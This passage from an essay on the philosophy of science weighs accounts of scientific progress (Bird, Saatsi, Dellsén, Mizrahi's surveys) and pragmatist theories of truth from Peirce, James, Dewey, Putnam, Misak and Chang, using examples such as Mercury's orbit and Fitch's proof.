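Nobody can know a falsehood, so Bird also has to explain how science can progress from one false theory to another. His solution is to weaken the theories. "Planets travel in ellipses" is false, because the planets pull on one another, but "planets travel approximately in ellipses" is true and astronomers can know it. Newton's figure of 532 arcseconds a century for Mercury is wrong, but "532, give or take 50" is true. As theories improve, scientists come to know more precise truths of this kind.

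Astronomers can check such a margin by observing Mercury. It is much harder to say in what respect a theory is approximately right about things that nobody observes. Juha Saatsi (2016), in *What is theoretical progress of science?*, develops this objection from Newton's theory, drawing on work by Jeffrey Barrett. After Einstein, physicists found a way to rewrite Newton's theory so that gravity is a curvature of spacetime there too, and no longer a force, without changing any of its predictions. In this version, the law of gravity for empty space is

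R_ab = 0

where R_ab, the Ricci tensor, describes one aspect of the curvature. Einstein's law for empty space has the same form. Newton's theory was therefore close to Einstein's in a precise respect, but neither Newton nor his contemporaries could have known this. They had no later theory to compare it with and could not have stated the truth that Bird's account requires them to have known.

Bird's defenders might say that scientists who adopt a better theory at least learn what was wrong with the old one. Saatsi grants this, but thinks that part of the progress lies in what the new theory gets right. Niiniluoto adds that some changes do not fit Bird's pattern. Astronomers rejected Ptolemy's theory that the planets circle the Earth, and did not keep it as approximately true. These objections do not affect Bird's treatment of predictions, because Newton's contemporaries could know that his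 theory predicted many motions to within a small error. A realist who wants to say that they also made progress on the nature of gravity needs a different account.

Saatsi proposes that science makes theoretical progress if a theory with better evidence than its predecessor also "latches" better onto unobservable reality. A theory latches onto reality if its predictions succeed because it represents some unobservable features correctly. To latch better, a new theory must also predict more successfully, and must do so because of what it gets right. Suppose a hidden network has 11 nodes, and some observable effect depends only on the number of nodes being a prime between 10 and 20. Although 12 is closer to 11 than 19 is, the theory that there are 19 nodes predicts the effect for the right reason and the theory that there are 12 does not. Saatsi requires supporting evidence, so he agrees with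 Bird that progress cannot come by luck, but he does not require knowledge.

In *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, Dellsén argues against requiring even the justification needed for knowledge. Scientists who know that most or all earlier theories in their field were false may rarely have such justification for a new one. Bird's account would then make progress implausibly rare.

### Dellsén's account of progress as understanding

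Dellsén (2016), in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding*, defines scientific progress in terms of understanding rather than knowledge. He says that people partly understand something if they grasp how to correctly explain or predict some aspects of it in the right sort of circumstances. Grasping an explanation includes being able to work out what would happen if conditions were somewhat different, so memorising it is not enough. On his account, science progresses if and only if scientists come to understand more of the world, in this sense, than they did before. They need not have justification for the theories they use, or even believe them. The theories may also contain falsehoods, as long as these make no difference to what the theories explain. For example, the ideal gas model ignores collisions between molecules, but many of its explanations still hold.

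A person can have knowledge or understanding without the other. Someone might know the height of a flagpole, the position of the Sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, yet not see how these determine the length of the flagpole's shadow. Dellsén's main example of understanding without knowledge is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, particles visible under a microscope should move about. He wrote that this movement might be Brownian motion, but that his information was too imprecise to judge. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed. Einstein therefore had an explanation without knowing that the theory was true or that the movements he derived were real, and Dellsén thinks this was clearly progress.

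Bird could reply that Einstein did gain some knowledge, namely that the molecular theory would explain the motion if the theory were true and the motion real. But a false theory could yield the same kind of knowledge. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had devised a theory that implied this, he would have known that the theory, if true, would explain the splitting. Bird himself denies that this would be progress.

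The example is a serious problem for Bird, but it does not favour understanding over truth. Niiniluoto can say that Einstein found a true explanation of the particles' movement. On Niiniluoto's account, that is progress whether or not Einstein was justified in believing it.

Dellsén also argues that some knowledge is not progress because it brings no understanding. Births outside Berlin's hospitals rise with the number of storks around the city. Someone who discovered this correlation would know something new, but would not understand births or storks any better. Dellsén allows that gathering such facts can promote progress. Bird replies that scientists do make progress when they catalogue stars, and offers the discovery of X-rays as a counterexample. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen found a penetrating radiation that he could not identify, so he called it "X". Bird is objecting to a 2023 version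 of Dellsén's account, which defines understanding by relations of dependence, such as what causes something or what it is made of. Bird says that the discovery that X-rays exist involved no such relations.

Röntgen also found that bone blocks the rays more than flesh does. This is a relation of dependence, and knowing it allowed him to predict what a photographic plate would show, so Dellsén could count much of Röntgen's work as progress. But the discovery that the rays exist seems to have been progress by itself, and if it was, Dellsén's account is too narrow.

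### What scientists and the public call progress

Moti Mizrahi examined what scientists say when they honour a discovery, to avoid relying on intuitions about imagined cases. In 2013 he analysed the speeches and lectures for two Nobel Prizes, Ivan Pavlov's in 1904 for work on digestion and Karl Landsteiner's in 1930 for the discovery of human blood groups. The speaker who presented Pavlov's prize described the aim of science as "the acquisition of knowledge". Speakers compared what scientists knew before and after the discovery, and praised new methods and medical uses as well as new facts. Mizrahi concluded that scientists judge progress by knowledge, including knowledge of how to do things, such as transfuse blood safely.

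Two prizes are a small sample. They are also a poor test of the rival accounts, because prize committees tend to reward discoveries that scientists have already confirmed, explained and put to use. In such cases, truth, knowledge and understanding increase together.

In 2014 Mizrahi and Wesley Buckwalter separated some of these factors in an experiment. They recruited participants online in the United States, and their reported statistics imply that there were 397. Each participant read one of eight stories in which a computer program leads scientists to particles that travel faster than light. In every story the particles are real. The program either proves mathematically that they exist (a theoretical goal) or produces them (a technological goal). It does this during either routine calculations or a freak power surge, and afterwards the scientists either work out how the program did it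 or fail to. The table gives the average ratings of progress.

| Story | Theoretical goal | Technological goal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine run, scientists work out how | 5.51 | 6.05 |
| Power surge, scientists work out how | 5.77 | 6.00 |
| Routine run, scientists fail to | 4.83 | 4.42 |
| Power surge, scientists fail to | 4.69 | 4.58 |

Participants gave higher ratings when the scientists worked out how the program had succeeded, by about 0.9 points for the theoretical goal and 1.5 for the technological one (F(1,389) = 67.34, p < 0.01). Whether the result came from a routine run or a power surge made no detectable difference (F(1,389) = 0.15, p = 0.70). This supports Bird only partly, because participants cared whether the scientists could explain their result but apparently not whether it arose by accident. The first finding fits Dellsén's view equally well, since scientists who work out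 how a program succeeded gain understanding as well as justification.

Niiniluoto objects that such data cannot settle what progress is, because the question is what should count as an improvement, and scientists can be wrong about that. Mizrahi, in *The Contemporary Scientific Progress Debate in Philosophy of Science and Empirical Evidence*, replies that thought experiments have not settled it either, and that inconclusive evidence is still evidence. He is partly right, because when a philosopher calls a verdict "clearly wrong", a survey can show how many people share that reaction, although it cannot show that the reaction is correct.

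Later studies have used larger samples. In *Conceptions of Scientific Progress in Scientific Practice* (2021), Mizrahi searched a large body of scientific writing and found some support for the knowledge and understanding accounts over the truth account. His later study counted journal articles from the 1900s to the 2020s containing phrases such as "know that" and "know how". The two counts had a correlation of 0.99 across 13 decades, which Mizrahi takes as evidence against a sharp line between scientific and technological progress. But these were raw counts, and because the number of articles grew enormously over the period, almost any two common phrases would have risen together.

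In *The Centrality of Progressive Realism to the Scientific Realism Debate*, Beebe and Dellsén analysed answers from 1,798 scholars in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. The scholars were asked whether progress is a matter of getting closer to the underlying truth about reality, and their average answer was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant complete agreement. The questionnaire did not offer knowledge or understanding as alternatives. Someone who thinks progress requires knowledge could also agree with the statement, since knowledge requires truth.

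### The same accounts with a pragmatist notion of truth

Knowledge implies truth, and Dellsén requires the parts of a theory that explain or predict to be true, so both accounts depend on what truth is. If the truth is what inquiry would settle on, as Peirce held, little changes. A lucky guess could still agree with the opinion investigators would eventually reach, so Bird could still distinguish true belief from knowledge. Saatsi's objection would also stand, because Newton could not have foreseen that opinion.

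Bird's argument is weaker if Dewey's warranted assertibility replaces truth. A claim becomes warranted only through inquiry, so nobody could hold a true belief by luck. Bird could still deny that Blondlot made progress, but he could no longer use the example to show that progress requires more than truth.

On Chang's view, a statement is true to the extent that people can rely on it in coherent activities. Dellsén's contrast between Einstein and Oresme would still hold on this view, because physicists can rely on the molecular theory to predict how particles move, whereas nobody can rely on goat's blood to split a diamond. Dellsén already counts the ability to predict as a kind of understanding, so his account needs the least revision. Saatsi's account needs the most, because he wants what a theory gets right to explain its success, and getting something right cannot explain success if it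 simply consists in success.

Stegenga (2024), in *Justifying scientific progress*, avoids the question by defining progress as a change in justification, with no requirement of truth. Dellsén and Norton, in *Dejustifying Scientific Progress*, object that misleading evidence and the destruction of good evidence also change what scientists are justified in believing. Counting only changes that make true beliefs more likely would exclude these cases, but it would also bring truth back into the definition.

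## Truth as what inquiry would settle on

Peirce reached his account of truth through a theory of meaning. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he proposed a rule for working out what any idea means, then applied it to the idea of reality.

### The pragmatic maxim

Peirce distinguished three grades of clarity. Someone with the first grade can use an idea with confidence, for example by telling hard things from soft ones. Someone with the second can also define it. The logic books of his day covered only these two. To reach the third, Peirce thought, we should ask what practical effects we take the object of the idea to have. Our conception of these effects "is the whole of our conception of the object". Under this rule, known as the pragmatic maxim, calling a thing hard means that many other substances will not scratch it, and calling it heavy means that it will fall if nothing holds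 it up.

The maxim rests on Peirce's view that a belief is a habit of action. On this view, two beliefs that would lead to the same actions in all possible circumstances are one belief in different words. He complained about a book on mechanics that claimed we understand the effects of force but not what force itself is. In his view, anyone who knows how forces change the motion of bodies knows everything that the word "force" means.

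Peirce first defined the real as whatever has its characteristics regardless of what anybody thinks they are. He accepted this definition but did not find it clear enough, so he applied the maxim:

1. Real things affect us by causing beliefs. Since people also believe in fictions, we need to know what practical difference there is between a true belief and a false one.
2. People can settle their opinions by clinging to what they already think, by obeying an authority, or by accepting whatever seems agreeable to reason. None of these methods can be relied on to bring people with different opinions together.
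3. Scientific investigation does bring them together, because something outside the investigators constrains the result.
4. A true belief is therefore one on which investigators will eventually agree, however far apart they start.

Peirce defines the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as what that opinion represents. His example is the speed of light. Some investigators timed the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, while others used laboratory methods devised by Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault. Their results differed at first but grew closer as each method improved.

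This seems to conflict with his first definition, because it makes the real depend on an opinion. Peirce replied that reality is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general. Humans might hold a false opinion until they went extinct, but the true opinion would still be the one that another species would reach if it investigated for long enough.

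Peirce did not reject the correspondence theory. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, places it at Peirce's second grade of clarity, as a correct definition that gives an inquirer no expectations about what will happen. Peirce's account adds the expectation that further inquiry will not overturn a true statement.

### From what will happen to what would happen

In 1878 Peirce wrote that scientists were "fully persuaded" that investigation would answer every question they could apply it to. In a later version of the sentence, they had only "a cheerful hope". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1901 description of truth as agreement with the limit "towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". He compared this limit to π. The value 3.14159 is slightly wrong, and a longer calculation reduces the error but never removes it.

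In Peirce's later version, truth depends on what people would believe if they continued to investigate well, so it does not require anyone to finish inquiring. Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on Earth would be too busy keeping warm to have wise opinions, but Peirce's account does not depend on what the last survivor thinks.

The change also affected his view of untested things. In 1878 he considered a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He thought calling it soft would be an awkward way of speaking but not false. In 1905 he withdrew this and held that the diamond really would have resisted scratching. His later account of truth needs real facts about what would have happened.

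### Progress as movement towards the settled opinion

On Peirce's view, science makes real progress when scientists' beliefs move towards the opinion that would survive all further inquiry. As in Niiniluoto's account, scientists can mistake estimated progress for real progress, and a lucky guess can count as real progress.

Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, attributes to Peirce the thesis that scientific methods are justified because they correct their own errors. She reads him as requiring severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would very probably have exposed any error.

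Suppose a trial finds more cancer among women who take a hormone than among women who do not, and a difference at least this large would occur in only 1% of trials if the hormone were harmless. The result may still be a fluke. But if the hormone is harmless, the chance that three further independent trials will all give such a result is one in a million. So if researchers wrongly conclude that the hormone causes cancer, they will probably discover the mistake if they continue testing. This gives Peirce a reason to expect progress, at least on questions that scientists can test repeatedly.

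### Laudan's objection that convergence becomes trivial

Laudan objected in 1984 that if truth is defined as the limit of inquiry, then it is a tautology that inquiry has truth as its limit. But a claim that science progresses should be one that could turn out false.

Niiniluoto, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that Peirce did not make this mistake, because he realised that truth and the limit of inquiry coincide at best with probability one. An event can have probability one without being logically necessary. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, it will land tails at least once with probability one, yet an endless run of heads involves no contradiction. Endless sampling could likewise, in principle, go on misleading us, so the claim that inquiry reaches the truth is substantive.

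On this reply, however, truth cannot simply be what endless inquiry arrives at, because such inquiry could miss the truth, if only with probability zero. Niiniluoto defends Peirce's theory of inquiry by separating it from the definition of truth that Laudan attacked.

A follower of Peirce who wants to keep the definition can instead answer that it guarantees only that any opinion inquiry would settle on is true. It does not guarantee that inquiry would settle on anything, or that scientists' present methods are leading them toward a settled opinion. Measurements of the speed of light, for example, might have drifted apart forever. Progress is therefore not trivial on this view, although the settled opinion cannot, by definition, be false.

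### Quine's objection about nearness

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine objected to talk of a limit of theories. A limit is something that a series gets nearer to, and "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories.

Robert Almeder replied that the limit applies to the probability that a proposition is correct, which rises towards 1. This is a poor reading of Peirce, who refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses. He thought doing so would make sense only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries", so that we could count those in which a hypothesis held.

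In *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, Liszka (2019) argues that for Peirce the method of testing, not the theories, approximates to the truth. He bases this on the law of large numbers. Suppose two thirds of the beans in a very large sack are white. The proportion of white beans in a random sample of 100 has about a 17% chance of being within one percentage point of the true figure, compared with about 97% for a sample of 10,000. Liszka concludes that Peirce had more than a hope that inquiry can reach the truth, because mathematics proves it is possible.

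The theorem proves this for beans, but it assumes that the samples are random and that the sack stays the same, and it applies only once someone has decided what to count. It does not guarantee that physicists testing Newton's theory will ever think of Einstein's. In a more modest reply, Peter Skagestad grants that "nearer to the truth" is vague for theories in general, but says it becomes exact in sciences mature enough to measure their quantities statistically.

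Legg proposes to compare theories by their predictions. If one theory only adds a hypothesis to another, and that hypothesis successfully predicts something new, she counts the expanded theory as nearer to the truth. She does not require it to make more true predictions than false ones. Copernicus's theory won support through its other predictions, even though it implied that Venus should change noticeably in apparent size, which astronomers could not see before the telescope. Legg assumes that a theory cannot keep gaining predictive power forever while moving away from the truth. That is plausible, but van Fraassen could accept her comparisons as a ranking by empirical adequacy.

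In *Successful science without miracles*, Niiniluoto regards his measure of truthlikeness as an answer to Quine, though he says it presupposes the correspondence theory. But the formula needs only a list of answers, a distance between them and a target, so a follower of Peirce could use the answer inquiry would settle on as the target. Quine's objection then holds only where nobody can define the distance between answers, as with rival accounts of what gravity is, and there it is as much a problem for Niiniluoto as for Peirce.

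### Buried secrets

Suppose an oak had exactly 20,316 leaves on a certain day in 1700, but nobody counted them and no trace of the number remains. The statement that it had 20,316 leaves seems to be true, although no future investigation would settle on it. Peirce discussed such "buried secrets" in 1878, including lost books and forgotten events.

He answered that we cannot tell what investigation might discover if it continued for a million or a billion years. Not long before, people would have thought it impossible to learn what distant stars are made of, but astronomers then found out by analysing starlight. This is a good reason not to declare a question unanswerable too soon, but it does not show that every past event has left a trace, which is hard to believe in the case of the leaves.

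The later version of his account has a better answer. The statement about the oak is true because anyone who had counted the leaves carefully that day would have got 20,316. A realist will ask why they would have got that number, and the obvious explanation is that there were that many leaves. So the answer correctly counts the statement as true, but it makes the result of inquiry look like a consequence of the truth, as correspondence theorists hold.

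According to Legg, Christopher Hookway thinks that Peirce came to treat agreement as a hope that guides inquiry. On this reading, people who investigate a question must hope that it has an answer they can find, but they need not claim that every question has one. Lost facts are then only a small problem for Peirce's account of progress, because scientists make no progress on questions they cannot investigate.

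### Fitch's proof

In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if it is possible to know every truth, then someone at some time does know every truth, though not necessarily the same person each time. The proof assumes that people can know only what is true, and that anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that for every truth, it is possible for someone to know it.
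2. Suppose also that p is a truth that nobody ever knows.
3. Then the statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true.
4. By step 1, it is possible for someone to know this whole statement.
5. A person who knew it would know its first half, p.
6. That person would also know its second half, that nobody ever knows p. Since people can know only what is true, nobody would know p.
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so it is impossible to know the whole statement. But this contradicts step 4.
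8. If step 1 is correct, step 2 must therefore be false, which means that there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

The conclusion is hard to accept, because surely nobody will ever know how many leaves the oak had. It might not have troubled Peirce in 1878, when he thought investigators were fated to agree on the truth in the end. It is a greater problem for the later version, which was meant to avoid any claim about what people will actually find out.

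Peirce's account is about settled belief rather than knowledge, but a similar example applies to it. Consider the statement "The oak had 20,316 leaves, and nobody ever investigates how many it had". This may well be true, but investigating the number would make it false, so inquiry would never settle on it.

In *The Taming of the True* (1997), Neil Tennant replies by limiting the principle in step 1 to statements that someone could know without contradiction. This blocks the proof, though critics call the restriction ad hoc. Another reply, based on Hookway's reading, is that people who investigate the leaves must hope to find the number but need not hope to establish that nobody ever investigates it. With either reply, Peirce's account no longer explains what truth is for every statement. It can still serve as a measure of scientific progress, since scientists rarely try to establish statements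 of this kind.

### Putnam, Wright and Misak

In 1981 Hilary Putnam proposed that a statement is true if people would be justified in asserting it under ideal conditions. A statement that seems justified today can therefore be false, but no statement can be true if it could not be justified even under ideal conditions. By then Putnam had rejected metaphysical realism, partly because of an argument from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. He wanted to keep truth objective without assuming that anyone could compare our theories with the world from outside them.

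Putnam later gave up the proposal because he could not explain what makes conditions ideal. Judging this from outside all our theories would require the "God's Eye" view that he had ruled out, while judging it from inside our present theory would be circular, since we would be using the theory to set the conditions for its own truth. For example, good conditions for observing Mercury seem to be those in which astronomers see the planet where it really is, which already relies on the idea of truth. By the mid-1990s, Putnam had come to think that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs that actually obtain.

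Crispin Wright (1992) calls a statement superassertible if someone has, or could have, a justification for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. This definition does not appeal to ideal conditions. Wright did not equate superassertibility with truth in every subject. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, describes Wright's kind of view as holding that truth may be correspondence in science, coherence with axioms in mathematics, and superassertibility in ethics or comedy.

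Misak thinks that one concept of truth is enough, and that only the ways of assessing beliefs differ between subjects. Following Peirce and Ramsey, she treats a true belief as one that no further experience or argument would overturn. She does not offer this as a definition. Her aim since the 1990s has been to elucidate truth, by explaining what people commit themselves to when they call a belief true. In the 2026 essay she adopts a list of "marks" of truth from the British philosopher David Wiggins:

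- Truth is a primary standard by which we assess beliefs.
- Under favourable circumstances people converge on a true belief, and the best explanation of this depends on its being true.
- A belief has to answer to something other than itself.
- Every true belief is true in virtue of something.
- If we join true beliefs with "and", the result is true.

Misak applies the second and third marks to the shape of the Earth. People who believe the Earth is round can explain why the Pole Star is high in the northern sky and is not visible in the south. She traces belief in a flat Earth to conspiracy theories and politics, so it is not responsive to the evidence in the same way.

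Because the marks do not define truth, Misak can allow that some truths are beyond the reach of inquiry. Fitch's proof and buried secrets are therefore weaker objections to her view. But if the truth of a belief helps explain why people converge on it, truth cannot consist only in their convergence. She accepts talk of "correspondence" with the facts, but thinks it explains little until we say what makes a belief a good one. Elsewhere in the essay she writes that truth "is indefeasible belief", which sounds like a definition and would revive the old objections.

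### Rebuilding Whewell's theory of progress

Van der Merwe, in *A Pragmatist Reboot of William Whewell's Theory of Scientific Progress*, uses superassertibility to construct a measure of scientific progress, although none of these three proposals was designed as one. Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher of science, thought that scientists first bring facts together under a concept and then test the resulting hypothesis on new facts. The best theories then achieve what he called consilience, in which hypotheses about different kinds of fact turn out to be consequences of a single theory. Newton achieved this when he explained the motions of planets and falling bodies by the same laws.

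Whewell added two further stages. He believed that a theory could become so well established that nobody could conceive of it being false, which made it a necessary truth and offered a glimpse of the mind of God. His model was Newton's physics, and his view is hard to believe now that Einstein's physics has replaced it. Van der Merwe drops both stages and replaces necessary truth with superassertibility. On his account, theories become "increasingly superassertible" as they survive tests and unify more kinds of fact. His example is the theory that humans are changing the climate, which draws on physics, chemistry, oceanography and meteorology.

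Consilience is a plausible sign of progress, because a false theory is less likely to succeed in several unrelated fields. But by Wright's definition, a statement cannot become "increasingly" superassertible, because either some justification for it would survive every improvement in our information or none would. Passing another test gives us more reason to think that the statement is superassertible, but does not change whether it is. The rising degree of superassertibility that van der Merwe describes is therefore better understood as estimated progress. Real progress would mean replacing theories that further inquiry would overturn with theories that it would not. But that definition does not count a step from one false theory to a better one as progress, and Popper wanted a notion of truthlikeness to cover such steps.

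### Mercury and the settled opinion

Mercury's orbit is like Peirce's example of the speed of light, because later work has supported Newcomb's correction of Le Verrier's figure. If inquiry would settle on a total advance of 575 arcseconds a century, that is the true figure on Peirce's account too. Newton's and Einstein's predictions therefore keep their earlier min-sum scores.

Peirce's account makes more difference to the question of what gravity is. A correspondence theorist can ask whether Newton's theory is closer to the truth in its usual version, which has a force, or in the version with curved spacetime that Saatsi discusses. If the two versions have all the same practical effects, then by the pragmatic maxim they express the same belief, and there is nothing for inquiry to settle. Einstein's theory has different effects, so a Peircean can ask whether it is closer than Newton's to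 the opinion that would survive inquiry.

Nobody knows what that opinion is. Many physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace general relativity, so we can only estimate that Einstein's account of gravity as a whole is closer to it than Newton's. Narrower claims are easier to judge. Before 1859 astronomers had good reason to think that Newton's law and the known planets accounted for all of Mercury's motion. Le Verrier's calculation removed that justification, so the claim was never superassertible. The claim that the perihelion advances by about 575 arcseconds a century has survived every test so far, which is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that it is superassertible.

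## Truth as what works: James, Dewey and Chang

Peirce tied truth to the opinion that inquiry would settle on. James and Dewey paid more attention to what beliefs already do for the people who hold them, and Hasok Chang has developed their approach into an account of scientific progress.

### James: an idea becomes true

In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, a 1907 lecture, William James accepts the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of our ideas with reality, but asks what "agreement" means. The popular answer is that a true idea copies its object. People who shut their eyes and picture a clock on the wall have a rough copy of its dial. But unless they are clockmakers, their idea of its mechanism copies very little, and it is hard to see what an idea of the spring's elasticity could copy.

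James explains an idea's agreement with reality by the practical difference that truth makes. Suppose someone lost and starving in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks there is a house at the end of it. If the thought is true, following the path leads to the house. For James, an idea agrees with a reality if it guides us to that reality or helps us deal with it better than we otherwise would. He concludes that "Truth happens to an idea", meaning that an idea becomes true as we verify it rather than having truth as a fixed property.

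James holds that an idea we could verify is as good as one we have verified, so the many beliefs we never check can still be true. He says that most truth rests "on a credit system", like banknotes that people accept as long as nobody refuses them. We can rely on Japan's existence without having been there, but the system would collapse if nobody ever checked anything.

James says we can call the thought about the house useful because it is true, or true because it is useful. Both descriptions mean that we can verify the idea and that events bear it out. "True" is his name for an idea that starts the process of verification, and "useful" is his name for what the idea does once the process is complete. In this passage, an idea is useful because it guides someone to the thing it is about, not because it is pleasant to believe.

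In his best-known sentence on truth, James writes that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He adds that he means expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because an idea that fits all our experience so far may not fit what comes next. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, worked for centuries, and James calls it true "within those borders of experience" but absolutely false. By absolute truth he means what no further experience will ever alter, which is close to Peirce's settled opinion. In the meantime, he writes, people have to live by the truth they can get today and "be ready tomorrow to call it falsehood".

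For James, a new theory must disturb earlier beliefs as little as possible and lead to something observable that we can verify exactly. If two theories do equally well, we choose the one we find more elegant or economical. James was not a scientific realist about the unobservable parts of physics. He thought it was as if reality consisted of ether, atoms or electrons, but warned his audience not to take this literally.

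### Kitcher's reading of James

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Pragmatism and Realism* that James was trying to explain correspondence, which his opponents left vague. Many other readers have taken James to be replacing correspondence with usefulness. James did accept the dictionary definition of truth, and he repeatedly insisted that real objects exist. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), which includes replies to his critics, he wrote that in innumerable cases an idea works only because its object exists.

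James argued that his idea of Memorial Hall, a building at Harvard, refers to that building because he can lead someone to it, recognise it on arrival and describe its history and uses. Kitcher starts from this example to develop an account of reference, the relation between words and things that Tarski's definition of truth leaves unexplained. He extends the account to people who find their way with a map, whose success depends partly on how the map's symbols match their surroundings. Once practical activity has fixed what words refer to, Tarski's rules give the conditions under which sentences are true.

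Kitcher also explains James's claim that truth happens to an idea. People divide the world into objects in ways that suit their purposes. A geologist and a keen walker might draw the boundary of Manhattan in different places and give different figures for its area without contradicting each other. Once people have fixed a language, the truth of its sentences does not change. But they may stop using a language that no longer serves their aims, and on Kitcher's reading, James calls a sentence true only while its language remains adequate.

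Kitcher distinguishes success in dealing with the world, such as a geneticist's use of a genetic map to alter bacteria, from cultural success, such as the popularity of a tune or a fashion. A false doctrine may have cultural success, because millions of people can be wrong. Kitcher connects only the first kind of success with truth, and he thinks James's words about the long run show that James did too.

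Kitcher's reading fits James's opening definition better than some of his later statements. James also describes truth in the 1907 lecture as "simply a collective name for verification-processes", and in 1909 he wrote that the truth of an idea will mean "only its workings". On Kitcher's account, an idea works because it corresponds to something. James says that it works because its object exists, and he uses "truth" only for the working itself or for whatever in the idea produces it. A realist can accept Kitcher's version of pragmatism, but it is doubtful that James held exactly that version.

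### Dewey: a key that fits a lock

John Dewey wrote in 1911 that truth, for science, means beliefs that result from the best available methods of inquiry. His broad view of science included cooking and repairing small engines. In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), he replaced both "truth" and "knowledge" with "warranted assertibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the index to this 527-page book has only one reference to truth, which leads to a footnote about Peirce.

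In a 1941 reply to Bertrand Russell, Dewey distinguished propositions from judgments. For Dewey, a proposition is a working hypothesis used in an inquiry. It may be relevant or irrelevant, but only a judgment, the settled outcome of the inquiry, can be true or false. Le Verrier's claim that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus would have been a proposition until astronomers found Neptune in 1846. On Dewey's view, inquiry made the claim true, though it did not bring the planet into existence. This sounds odd, because most people would say Le Verrier was already right before anyone looked. W. V. Quine thought Dewey had avoided the word "true" in order to "limp along with warranted belief".

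Dewey nevertheless thought that only his view deserved the name "correspondence theory". He meant that a solution answers a problem "as a key answers to conditions imposed by a lock". Inquirers cannot make a key fit by wanting it to, but a key does not have to look like the lock, and keys of different shapes may open the same one. The comparison therefore allows for several good answers to one problem, a possibility that Chang takes much further.

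### Three objections from Russell and others

Russell and Arthur Lovejoy objected that there are useful falsehoods and useless truths. A patient's mistaken confidence may help them through an illness, while the number of leaves on a particular oak in 1700 is no use to anyone. On useless truths, James replied that almost any fact may become important some day, so people store "extra truths" in their memories and reference books. He held that a fact that never becomes important is still true if we could verify it.

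James answered that useful falsehoods lead people astray in the long run. This is plausible for beliefs that people keep acting on, but people may never have the experience that would expose some false beliefs. James also got into difficulty over the Absolute, the all-embracing mind in which idealist philosophers believed. He had said that belief in it was true in so far as it gave people "moral holidays", or occasional relief from worry about the state of the world. In *The Meaning of Truth* he regretted his "unguarded language" and withdrew the concession.

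Russell also argued that on James's definition "Other people exist" means the same as "It is useful to believe that other people exist", and so could be true even if they did not. James replied that the belief is about other people, whereas his account is about the belief. Someone might call a speech eloquent because of its effect on an audience, but that would not make it a speech about eloquence. He added that anyone who calls an opinion true expects to find its object, or sure signs of it. James's reply deals with the charge that he had changed the subject of the belief. It is less successful against the charge that the belief could be true even if other people did not exist, because James also said that a pragmatist who thought Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays could regard James's belief that Shakespeare wrote them as "perfectly true for me".

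Critics including J. E. Creighton in 1908 and Susan Stebbing in 1914 held that usefulness is at most a test of truth, and that choosing a test requires knowing what truth is. Dewey could reply, as Haack does, that pragmatists draw no sharp line between a test and a definition. James denied that he was proposing a test. He thought that good consequences may sometimes be a sign of truth, but that they mainly explain why people have beliefs and call some of them true.

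The history of temperature counts against the critics' premise. People made thermometers in the seventeenth century, long before they had a sound theory of temperature, and improved them by comparing one with another. Physicists later used a theory of heat to correct their thermometers. A test can therefore be useful before anyone has defined what it measures, even though the test is not itself the definition.

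Russell also complained that usefulness is at least as hard to judge as truth. He thought it "far easier" to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible are good on the whole. James agreed, but said that nobody has to make this calculation before believing something. He thought that the consequences of a belief help to sustain it whether or not the believer thinks about them. This reply is reasonable if James only wanted to explain what truth is, but it does not help scientists choose between theories, because they need a kind of usefulness they can check.

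### Chang's definition of truth

Chang, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge, looks for this kind of usefulness in scientific practice. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), he treats knowledge mainly as an ability to do things, of which having reliable beliefs is only one part. Scientists carry out activities with particular aims, such as measuring a temperature, and combine these activities into larger systems of practice, such as Lavoisier's chemistry.

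An activity has operational coherence when its parts fit together to achieve its aim. In an everyday activity such as riding a bicycle, the rider has to coordinate their movements with one another and with the road. For the Global Positioning System (GPS), engineers have to make satellites, atomic clocks, radio signals and physical theories work together. Operational coherence is more than logical consistency, since a set of statements can be consistent without helping anyone to do anything.

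In his chapter on truth, Chang distinguishes secondary truth, which rests on the truth of other statements, from primary truth, which does not. He defines a statement as true in the primary sense to the extent that people can rely on it in coherent activities. For example, biologists rely on the statement that DNA carries hereditary information when they edit genes, and by this definition the success of such work makes the statement true.

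Truth in this sense comes in degrees. A statement is truer the greater the number and variety of coherent activities it supports. Chang thinks truth has many dimensions, so his definition does not produce a single score like Niiniluoto's Tr. One statement might support precise measurements in a narrow field and another rough predictions in many fields, with no obvious way to say which is truer overall.

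Chang defines reality in a similar way. Positrons are real to the extent that people can rely on their existence in coherent activities, such as medical scans that detect the radiation produced when positrons meet electrons.

Chang rejects correspondence to a mind-independent world because he thinks it gives scientists nothing to work with. A medical test that never misses an infection is a useful ideal, even if nobody achieves it, because researchers know what would count as an improvement. Chang argues that absolute truth is not an ideal of this kind, because "there is nothing we can actually do in order to approach" it. Niiniluoto would disagree, since he thinks scientists can estimate how close they are to the truth.

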